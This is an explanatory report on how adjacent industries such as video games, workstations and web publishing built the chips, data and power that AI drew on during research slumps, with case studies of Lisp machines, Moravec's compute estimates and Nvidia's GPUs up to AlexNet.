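# How other industries build AI's chips, data and power while AI research stalls

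## How AI's inputs can pile up while AI stalls

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to get computers to do work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face or answering a question in plain language. Most of its leading systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set these values by running the program over examples, a process called training that uses large amounts of computation, data and electricity. For a long time, AI researchers paid for little of this supply. People who wanted to play games, read web pages or own phones paid for it, even in years when AI research had little money. When the research revived, much of what it needed was already on sale or otherwise available. If AI research stalls for five years, it may therefore resume with more inputs than it had when it stopped, which is why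 people who forecast AI are interested in what other industries build in the meantime.

### Compute, data and power

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available to an AI system or used by it. A training run's compute is roughly the speed of one chip times the number of chips times the seconds they run. Since developers own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that does many simple calculations at once and was first sold for drawing game images. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

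Compute can grow even when budgets do not, because hardware can improve in price-performance, the calculation per second that one dollar buys. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much calculation per second after about 2.6 years and 3.7 times as much after five.

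Training data are the examples a model learns from. For a language model they are mostly text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Unlike a chip, the same page of text can serve several developers at once.

Power here means electricity and a place to use it. That place needs a grid connection, which is the right and the equipment to draw a stated amount of power at a site. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Its computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, considerably more than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

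### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall, and histories usually count two. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the first to a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, which showed how little an early neural network called the perceptron could do, and to two pessimistic reviews that the British and American governments commissioned. Both countries then cut funding sharply. Funding returned in the early 1980s for state programmes in Japan and the United States and for expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. Expert systems failed in situations their rules did not cover, and the second winter began in the late 1980s. Mitchell, who received her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

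The historian Thomas Haigh accepts only half of this. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. He found that membership in the field's main interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, though government funding for the large laboratories shrank. Haigh does accept the later slump, and in a second column for the same magazine he says it lasted two decades.

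Neural networks returned to favour around 2010. Mitchell credits huge datasets scraped from the Web, fast parallel chips and new training methods, and only the training methods came chiefly from AI researchers. The field then drew on the available hardware very quickly. According to *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the compute of the largest models doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is more than an elevenfold rise each year. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so most of the rise must have come from developers using more chips, and running them for longer, than they had chosen to before.

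### What an overhang is

An overhang is the gap between the inputs AI is using and the inputs it could quickly use if developers tried, or if the law let them. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines it almost the same way for the leading laboratories and proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the largest training run to date took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer could do one of 10<sup>28</sup> within months, the overhang is a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

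Data and power can be measured on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates the largest training run that each possible bottleneck would permit. The smallest of these limits sets the overhang. If the available chips would support a run 100 times larger than any so far, the available text one 30 times larger, and the available power one 10 times larger, then the overhang is 10, and more chips would not change it.

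Nobody has put a number on "quickly", but months are a reasonable reading, and a good part of the world's hardware could be obtained in that time. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that its machines took about three months to go from delivery to earning money. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic arranged to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of some 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. No developer could get all the existing supply, though, and Epoch AI assumes that one company could get between 10% and 40% of it. Experience also limits how quickly inputs can be used. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. An overhang is thus a stock of unused inputs, and whether a leap would follow a pause in AI is a separate and disputed question.

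The word "overhang" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. We might expect this because training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), an online essay, calculates how many copies of Llama 3 could run on the roughly 24,000 GPUs that Meta used to train it. Each GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens a second, and a copy working at a useful speed needs about 40, so the cluster could run 24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies at once. Epoch AI's more recent *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses similar reasoning to estimate 7 million workers' worth of output, but only on tasks that AI can already do.

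This older kind of overhang appears whenever a large model is finished, even if research has never paused. In a reply to a reader, AI Impacts said this use of the term had become less common.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page also uses the term for cases where new algorithms get far more out of existing machines. In its example, computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from better methods. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its writer's friends most often took the term to mean that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post rejects that meaning as useless, since good enough methods would need very little hardware, and recommends asking how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted. From here on, this report uses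 "overhang" in that last sense.

### Adjacent industries

An adjacent industry makes a product that its customers want for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI can also use that product or its by-products. A rough test is whether the customers would still buy the product if every AI laboratory closed.

Demand for game graphics can improve AI's chips while AI research stalls. Players wanted detailed moving pictures, so chip companies sold them GPUs, and neural networks happen to need large amounts of the same kind of simple arithmetic. If every AI lab had closed in 2005, players would still have bought new cards. Training data can also pile up without AI research, because people write web pages for readers and developers can collect them.

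Ranking the posts in a social media feed is much harder to classify. Users and advertisers have no particular interest in AI, which is a reason to call the business adjacent to AI. But the ranking is itself machine learning. Epoch AI notes that the programs that order an Instagram feed are large transformers, the same type of neural network behind chatbots. Outside estimates for mid-2025 are that about half of the AI compute at Meta, Instagram's owner, went to such ranking and the other half to the company's most advanced general models.

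AI's share of demand for an input is the fraction of sales that goes to AI developers and AI services. AI accounts for practically all of Meta's purchases of these chips if feed ranking counts as an AI service, but about half if it counts as an adjacent industry. The label matters less than what the buyers would do in a slowdown. Advertising would probably keep paying for the chips that ranking already needs, but growth in demand is more doubtful, because much of the reason to buy more chips for ranking came from the transformer, a product of AI research. Feed ranking is best treated as an adjacent industry that depends on AI, and any figure for AI's share should come with a note on how feed ranking was classified. The problem is not new. Mitchell recalls that machine learning specialists in the 1990s and 2000s were often quick to distinguish their work from AI, which then had a bad name,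 so a count made at that time might have left out much that would be included today.

### Three kinds of AI slowdown

A future stall could come about because research yields less, because spending falls, or because law caps training.

Research yields less when additional compute and data bring smaller improvements and nobody has found a better method. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a similar pause in the capacity of optical cables. Progress paused before the fourth generation because it required three simultaneous design changes, and once engineers had made all three, capacity caught up with the old trend. Inputs that pile up during such a stall help little until a better method arrives, and then they help a great deal.

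Spending can fall while research is still going well, if investors conclude that the returns will not come or will come too late. This kind of slowdown hurts the suppliers of inputs first and most. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, with no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards.

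A legal cap would forbid training runs above some number of operations. Companies could still run the models they had, and would still need chips and power for that, so purchases might fall by much less than if spending collapsed. But purchases could also fall further than the cap requires. AI Impacts argues that investors take a ban as a sign that the technology will not be the next big thing, so capital leaves quickly and talented people leave more slowly. The overhang matters here only if companies get around the cap or it ends suddenly, for example because a government repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires.

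The kinds of stall overlap in practice. In Mitchell's account of the AI winters, progress stalled first, and then enthusiasm, funding and jobs dried up. No government capped training in either winter, so they are direct evidence about stalls caused by disappointing research or lost funding, but only indirect evidence about a stall caused by a law.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to judge how far an adjacent industry helped AI, and whether it could do so again.

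1. What was AI's share of demand? If it was small, the industry could carry on without AI.
2. Who paid for development? The customers who buy a product today may not be the ones who covered the cost of inventing it, and a government or an earlier group of customers may have done so for reasons that no longer hold.
3. What had to be converted? A product made for someone else seldom suits AI as it stands. It may need new software or a change in its design, or AI developers may need permission to use it.
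4. How long does the thing last? A chip loses value every year as better ones come out, text keeps, and a grid connection stays with its site. Something that lasts only a few years has to be in production during the slowdown in order to be there at the end of it.

Everything else depends on AI's share of demand, as a toy example with two chip markets illustrates. Each market sells $100 billion of chips a year. AI developers buy 5% of the chips in one and 90% in the other. Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, so in both markets price-performance improves by 30% a year at full sales, and the rate of improvement falls in proportion when sales fall. AI developers then stop buying for five years while everyone else buys as before. When they return, they can rent a fifth of the chips that other customers bought over the previous three years, which is within Epoch AI's range of 10% to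 40%.

| | AI buys 5% | AI buys 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales once AI stops buying | $95 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly gain in price-performance | 28.5% | 3% |
| Calculation per dollar after five years, compared with the start | 3.5 times | 1.16 times |
| Chips that AI can rent on its return | $57 billion | $6 billion |
| The same, measured in AI's former purchases | 11.4 years' worth | 24 days' worth |

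If AI purchases had continued, a dollar would have bought 3.7 times as much calculation after five years in either market. The 5% market achieves nearly the same gain without AI, and other buyers end up with far more chips than AI used before. In the 90% market, the inputs stall along with AI. AI Impacts makes the same point with real products, noting that extremely fast cars account for effectively none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI.

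The rule that improvement falls in proportion to sales is crude and probably makes the 90% market look worse than it would be. Chip companies with idle factories would cut prices, and some gamers and scientists would buy chips they could not afford before. A company with other profitable products might pay for research through the bad years. AI developers could restart with the chips they had bought before the stop, but after five years without additions, that stock would be a poor basis for a leap.

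The result also depends on how broadly one defines the market. AI companies may buy nearly all of one model of chip and still account for a modest share of the work at the foundry, the company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. If AI companies stopped buying, that model might disappear while the foundry kept making phone and laptop chips and improving its methods. A designer could then later order a better AI chip from the same production lines.

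## Ordinary computers and the AI slump after 1987

The computer markets of the 1980s were roughly like the two chip markets in the toy example. AI researchers and AI companies bought most of the Lisp machines, computers whose hardware suited Lisp, the main programming language of AI. But they bought only a small fraction of the world's engineering workstations and desktop computers. When the AI business shrank after 1987, Lisp machines almost disappeared within six years. Ordinary computers kept getting cheaper and faster, and took over most of the Lisp machines' work.

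### A computer for one language

Lisp, short for "list processing", dates from the 1950s. A Lisp program stores everything, including its own instructions, as lists that can grow while the program runs. That suits researchers who do not know in advance what their program will have to represent. But the computer must constantly check what kind of data it is handling, and find and reclaim memory. The shared computers of the 1970s did both poorly. On the PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories, memory addresses had 18 bits, so a program could refer to only 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, locations.

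In the mid-1970s Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, of MIT's AI laboratory, built a computer designed to run Lisp. Its hardware kept a tag with every piece of data. Of 32 bits, four recorded whether the other 28 held a number, a character or another list, so checking the type of data took almost no extra time. Single instructions also did the work of several on an ordinary machine. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, repeats Knight's own comparison for a short program that calculates factorials, which took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on his machine.

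Members of the laboratory founded two companies in 1980 to sell such computers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, reports that LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Xerox offered a small model for $9,995 in 1985. In 1986 the whole market was about $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58%, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

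In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Weinreb divides the company's customers into two groups. The first, made up of universities, corporate research laboratories and similar places, wrote software on the machines. The second would have run programs written by others, as most computer buyers do. Symbolics knew it needed this second group, but only one outside company, the maker of a computer-aided design system, ever wrote a product solely for its machines.

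The American government paid for many of the machines indirectly, through grants from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to the laboratories that bought them. DARPA, which funds research for the military, was also the leading federal funder of AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

### How the market collapsed

The first part of the trouble was workstations, powerful single-user computers that companies such as Sun and Apollo sold to engineers for many kinds of work. At first they were no threat to Symbolics, because Lisp ran slowly on ordinary processors. Then programmers found better ways of translating Lisp for those processors. Weinreb says the results were not quite as good as on a Lisp machine but were good enough for most purposes. Workstations from different makers could also run the same growing body of Unix software, most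 of which Symbolics customers could not use.

Differences in their chips widened the gap between Lisp machines and workstations each year. Workstation makers bought processors from companies like Motorola and Intel, which could spread the cost of each new generation over a very large number of customers. Symbolics designed its own. Withington (1991), a Symbolics employee, explains in *The Lisp Machine* that the market was too small to pay for the newest production methods, so Lisp machines always lagged a few generations behind. Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987, but much of that went on things like its own high-resolution monitors, which other companies soon made better and more cheaply.

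By 1988 a Symbolics computer cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development, and could do other jobs too. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in fiscal 1987 and $55.6 million in fiscal 1988. According to Phillips, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one by 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its line in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

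LMI had failed first, in April 1987, but it is a poor example of the effect of cheap workstations. It built its early machines by hand, had sold only 23 by the end of 1983, and was losing customers to Symbolics well before the slump. Symbolics had its own failings, including feuding managers and ten-year leases on offices it did not need. But mismanagement cannot be the whole explanation, because Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had different managers and large businesses elsewhere, abandoned the same market.

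DARPA also cut its AI funding in the late 1980s, which hurt Symbolics because so many of its customers relied on DARPA grants. Graylin and colleagues attribute many of Symbolics's sales to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile shield. Weinreb disputes this and says their account is right if "Star Wars" is replaced with "DARPA". War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, reports that DARPA spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Program, which covered chips and computer design as well as AI software. The programme collapsed in 1993.

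Corporate customers were also losing patience with expert systems, whose promise had sold many of the machines. In 1986, forecasters expected the AI market to reach between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990, but it reached only around $400 million. None of these accounts measures how much of the fall came from the cuts, disappointment or cheaper competitors. However, the cuts and disappointment reduced the number of buyers, while workstations took many of those who were left.

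### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan tried to reach a similar goal with public money. Its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981, brought government, industry and universities together to make AI a reality by 1992. Britain responded with its Alvey programme in 1983, and American AI companies treated the Japanese project as a serious competitor. Japan also built special machines, for drawing logical inferences, and general-purpose computers overtook those as well.

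Japan's project did not depend on sales, so it could continue through a commercial slump that ruined LMI, but it still fell short. Phillips cites books that attribute this to excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research centre in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. Japan's experience is therefore only weak evidence for the point about special hardware, since the project might have disappointed on any computer.

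### One million instructions per second

AI researchers had benefited little from the general progress of computers since long before 1987, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he claims that the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew 100,000-fold. Funding was tighter than in the early years and more research groups shared it, so laboratories used each improvement to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones.

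The first four columns below show his figures for the machines that AI researchers used. The last column is calculated from those figures, with his "few million dollars" taken as $3 million.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed | What $3 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS | less than 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 30 MIPS |
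| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS | 300 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 3,000 MIPS |

At these prices, the cost of 1 MIPS fell by a factor of 3,000, or 6,000 if the 1960s machines ran at only half a MIPS. Both figures are well short of the 100,000 implied by Moravec's growth rates, in which computing power doubled every two years from 1960 to 1980 (a factor of about 1,000) and every 18 months during the 1980s (about another 100). Part of the difference may be that AI laboratories chose economical machines in the 1960s, so their starting price was unusually low.

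Neither number measures the overhang that AI could quickly have used. Three thousand personal computers did not add up to one fast machine in 1990, and the best supercomputers ran at about 1,000 MIPS. AI researchers could rarely use those supercomputers, because most were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency. Moravec suggested a smaller figure in his reply to the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He said that moving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have raised the power at each of those sites 100-fold, but the political damage would probably have cost the field 90% of its funding. A fair estimate of the usable gap in 1990 is therefore a factor of 100 to 1,000, and money was the main obstacle to closing it.

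These figures are rough. Moravec's prices are round numbers, and his 1 MIPS describes a typical program, leaving out exceptions such as chess, satellite photographs and the search for oil, where researchers had access to the largest computers. MIPS is also a crude measure. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, objected that it depends heavily on the test and the computer's design, and may be of little use for comparing very different kinds of machines. Moravec answered that the tests he used for recent machines usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 100 or more, but the estimates for 1960 are surely less accurate.

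The gap did not produce a leap in the 1990s. Moravec estimates that AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months from 1990 to 1998, they became 40 to 256 times faster. That leaves only a factor of about 2 to 12, out of a total increase of about 500-fold, that could have come from using more of the computing power already on sale. Researchers had mostly just stopped switching to cheaper machines. Training compute began its much steeper rise only in 2012, when the cheapest arithmetic came from chips made for video games.

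### Who the hardware was for

The slump in AI did not visibly slow ordinary computers. By Moravec's account, their doubling time was 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 by the late 1990s. Office workers and engineers paid for that progress, and AI researchers benefited later by adapting their software. Some of that adaptation was easy. Phillips reports that by 1999 the whole Symbolics software environment could run on a standard DEC Alpha processor, which imitated the old hardware at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips. The expert-system companies had more to do, since many had written their products in Lisp and their customers wanted them in ordinary languages.

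Robotics researchers had the same experience with other special machines. Moravec recalls several attempts to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS.

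The Lisp machine failed mainly because it had few buyers, and most of them depended on AI budgets. Phillips comes close to saying that special hardware always loses, because general chips improve faster and sell for less. But signal processors in modems and graphics hardware in personal computers were also special designs, and they had millions of buyers. Moravec accepted in 1998 that they had been worth building.

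### Would more compute have helped?

Many AI researchers of the period would have denied that a lack of computing power was holding them back. John McCarthy, who created Lisp and supervised Moravec's doctoral work, held that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI. He thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he humorously put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. On this view, weak methods caused the slump, and an unused stock of cheap computers was irrelevant.

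Hanson made the related objection that Moravec's best evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where results had improved as computers did. Many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to need so much computation. They chose problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers would not necessarily help with those.

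The expert systems of the 1980s fit Hanson's description quite well. Their builders had to extract rules from human specialists, keep the rules up to date, and connect the program to a company's databases, and Phillips found that customers put very few of these systems into use. A machine a hundred times faster would have solved none of those problems. Computing power did matter in some cases. The founder of i2 Technologies, which sold planning software to manufacturers, said that earlier computers lacked the power to represent a whole production process.

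Moravec's argument is stronger for perception. At about 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. More compute made a better method practical, so methods were weak partly because computers were. Extra compute in 1987 would therefore have helped research on speech and vision, but that research had little to do with the products then failing in the market.

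Moravec and Hanson then argued about whether to wait for better hardware. Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a $100,000 computer, and assumed that the price of computing halved every year and that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS. Their computers would be powerful enough in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million computers would reach that point in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that if large numbers of researchers could work together without losing efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day that hardware became cheap enough.

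Such a workforce did not stay available through the slump after 1987. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 with several colleagues to start a database company, and wrote its product for C++, then a new mainstream language, instead of Lisp.

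## Video games and the GPU

Like the Lisp machine, the GPU began as hardware for one kind of work, but it had far more buyers. Nvidia shipped its billionth GeForce, the graphics chip it sells to gamers, in January 2011, less than 12 years after the first, according to Nvidia's *Q4 2011 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011). Most of those years fell within the long slump in AI that Haigh describes. When researchers came back to neural networks around 2010, they could buy a suitable chip in a computer shop for a few hundred dollars.

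### One small program, millions of pixels

A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles. To draw it, the computer works out where each triangle's corners fall on the screen, finds the pixels the triangle covers, and colours them. A full-HD screen has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million. A game that redraws it 60 times a second must colour about 124 million pixels a second, and more where objects overlap.

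The same short program, called a shader, runs on every pixel of a surface. A simple shader multiplies the surface's colour by how directly the light falls on it. If the surface faces in the direction (n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, n<sub>3</sub>) and the light comes from (l<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>2</sub>, l<sub>3</sub>), the brightness is n<sub>1</sub>l<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>l<sub>2</sub> + n<sub>3</sub>l<sub>3</sub>. The calculation for each pixel doesn't depend on the results for the others, so a chip can work on many pixels at once.

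A computer's main processor, the CPU, is poorly suited to this. CPU designers want to run one long sequence of varied instructions quickly, so they use much of the chip to predict the next instructions and keep recent data close by. GPU designers use that space for arithmetic units that all carry out the same instruction on different pixels. They also give the chip a wide path to memory, because it has to look up part of a surface pattern for nearly every pixel.

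Each layer of a neural network does a longer version of the lighting sum. It takes a list of inputs x and produces a list of outputs. Each output is a weighted sum, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>, followed by a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and the chip can calculate each output without waiting for the others. Developers usually feed in examples in batches. With 128 examples, the layer multiplies a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 128 matrix, which takes 128 million multiplications. The second half of each training step, which works out how to adjust each weight, is also mostly matrix multiplication.

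Games and neural networks also tolerate small errors. Players don't notice a slightly wrong shade shown for a sixtieth of a second, so gaming chips used numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits because their errors build up over millions of steps. In this respect, gaming cards suited neural networks better than the work of most scientists who tried them first.

### From fixed circuits to CUDA

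*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) dates the GPU to Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999. Its circuits positioned and lit triangles using formulas fixed in the hardware. Game developers could change the settings but not write new formulas, and the chip had few uses besides graphics.

Game developers wanted effects that chip designers had not planned for, such as rippling water or realistic skin. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, let them write their own short shaders. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, described the next steps in a March 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Nvidia gave its shaders the standard 32-bit number format that ordinary processors used, so scientists could move a calculation to the card and expect a comparable answer. It then added Cg, a language for writing shaders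 that resembled the widely used C.

Scientists still had to write their calculations as graphics operations. To multiply two matrices, a programmer stored them as surface patterns, told the card to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each number in the answer, wrote the calculation as a pixel shader (a program that sets a pixel's colour), and read the answer from the finished picture. Each run of the shader could write only to its own pixel, which ruled out many methods and made others awkward. Microsoft researchers Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used pixel shaders this way for neural networks that read documents. Their *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) reports that the card ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as a CPU.

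Nvidia's GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, removed the need to disguise other calculations as graphics. Earlier cards had separate units for the corners of triangles and for pixels. The 8800 had 128 identical processors that could do either job or unrelated calculations, and they could share results through memory on the chip. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced with the card, let programmers write for those processors in a version of C without mentioning triangles or pixels. Dally and colleagues list simpler programming, 64-bit arithmetic and protection against errors among the features Nvidia added for scientific users. AI gained most from the simpler programming, since neural networks could work without the other two.

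### The cost of putting CUDA on every card

CUDA had hardly any users when it came out. Huang reasoned that programmers write for machines that many people own, and Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce chips a year. So the company put CUDA on all of them, "whether customers use it or not", and taught classes and promoted it at universities. Students and researchers who played games often had a suitable card already.

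Gamers would not pay extra for CUDA, which they did not use, so its cost came out of Nvidia's profits. Huang recalls that it raised the cost of a chip by 50% when Nvidia's gross margin was 35%. On those figures, the cost of making a chip that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, and the gross profit fell from $35 to $2.50. He says Nvidia's market value fell from about $7 billion to about $1.5 billion, and that the decision took a decade to pay off.

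Nvidia's accounts do not show an effect of that size. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2012), its annual filing to the American financial regulator, covers the five years to January 2012. In the first full year after the 8800 went on sale, the company made an operating profit of $836 million on revenue of $4.10 billion, and its shares rose by 19%. They fell by 69% the year after, when shares in the semiconductor industry as a whole fell by about 40% in a worldwide recession. Nvidia also took a $188 million charge that year for notebook chips that failed because of weak packaging material. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit instead of a $71 million loss.

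The share count and share-price index in the filing imply a market value of roughly $4 billion in January 2009, so Huang's figure of $1.5 billion is probably too low even for the worst weeks. CUDA was surely expensive, because the extra circuits took up room on every chip and the software took engineers years of work. But Nvidia did not report its cost separately, and other problems caused much of the fall in value that Huang associates with it. His recollection is therefore better evidence of Nvidia's reasons than of CUDA's cost.

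### Who bought Nvidia's chips in 2012

The company had revenue of $4.00 billion in its fiscal 2012, which ended on 29 January 2012, eight months before neural networks won the image-recognition contest that made them famous.

| Segment | What it sold | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | GeForce chips for PCs, chipsets, memory, a patent licence to Intel | $2,542 million | 63.6% |
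| Professional | Quadro cards for designers' workstations, Tesla cards for scientific computing | $864 million | 21.6% |
| Consumer products | Tegra chips for phones and tablets, game console royalties, chips for cars | $591 million | 14.8% |

Nvidia did not publish its revenue from games, but it can be roughly estimated. Nvidia (2012) reported $197 million in revenue from chipsets, a line it was closing. Intel had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion under a six-year licence, or about $250 million a year. Subtracting both from the GPU segment's revenue leaves about $2.1 billion, or 52% of the company's total, nearly all of it from GeForce. Some GeForce buyers only wanted smooth video or a better notebook. Royalties from game consoles were counted in the consumer segment, which had at most $231 million left after $360 million of Tegra sales. Games therefore brought in at most about 58% of revenue,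 and a fair guess is about half.

New games sustained GPU sales because each generation needed faster cards. According to Nvidia's *Q4 2012 Earnings Call Transcript* (2012), more than 80% of gamers had hardware below the recommended level for *Battlefield 3* when it came out in 2011, and sales of gaming GPUs rose significantly over the year. In a 2011 letter to Nvidia shareholders, Huang credited PC games and multimedia with building the industry that first took the company to $1 billion in revenue.

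Scientific computing was tiny by comparison. Tesla cards brought in just over $100 million in fiscal 2011, and their sales fell in fiscal 2012, according to the 10-K, which puts them at roughly 2.5% of the company's revenue. *A closer look at Nvidia's financial results* (2012), an article on the technology news site SemiAccurate, also describes Tesla as a small part of the professional segment.

AI's share was smaller still. In Nvidia's *2012 Annual Review* (2012), Huang told shareholders about researchers who used Tesla for chemistry, physics, seismic surveys and the risks of holding shares. He expected cloud companies' data centres to be the next big customers, but he did not mention AI. Nvidia's accounts would have counted researchers who bought GeForce cards for neural networks as gamers, and their purchases can hardly have changed the total. A thousand researchers each buying two $500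 cards that year would have supplied 0.025% of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia spent $1,003 million on research and development in fiscal 2012, a quarter of its revenue, and 5,042 of its 7,133 employees worked on it. Some of that money went to phone chips, but gamers, film studios and scientists all used the same few GPU designs. The whole Tesla business, which sold GPUs for scientific computing, took in about a tenth of what the company spent on research. A firm that sold only to scientists therefore could not have paid to develop a comparable chip, and one that sold only to AI researchers could not have started.

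### Neural networks on gaming cards

Three years after the GeForce 8800 appeared, Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford University published *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They trained a deep belief network, a type of neural network, on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008. For large networks, the card was up to 70 times faster than their program for a dual-core CPU. Training a network with 100 million adjustable weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

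Cireşan and colleagues, at a Swiss laboratory, showed that such a speed-up could revive an old method. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they used plain back-propagation, the standard training procedure since the 1980s. They trained a large network, with about 12 million weights, on a continual supply of slightly distorted copies of the training images. The network misread 0.35% of the test digits, the best result reported on that test until then. The result supports Moravec's view, against McCarthy's, that perception researchers lacked computing power more than theory. Handwritten digits were an easy subject, though, so this success did not prove that the approach would work on photographs.

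In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto described AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on gaming hardware. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia had advertised as the fastest available for gaming enthusiasts. The team combined several such networks to enter the 2012 ImageNet contest. For 15.3% of the test photographs, the correct label was not among the entry's five best guesses, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The graphics cards do not account for the whole improvement, because AlexNet also used newer methods such as dropout, which stops a network from memorising its examples.

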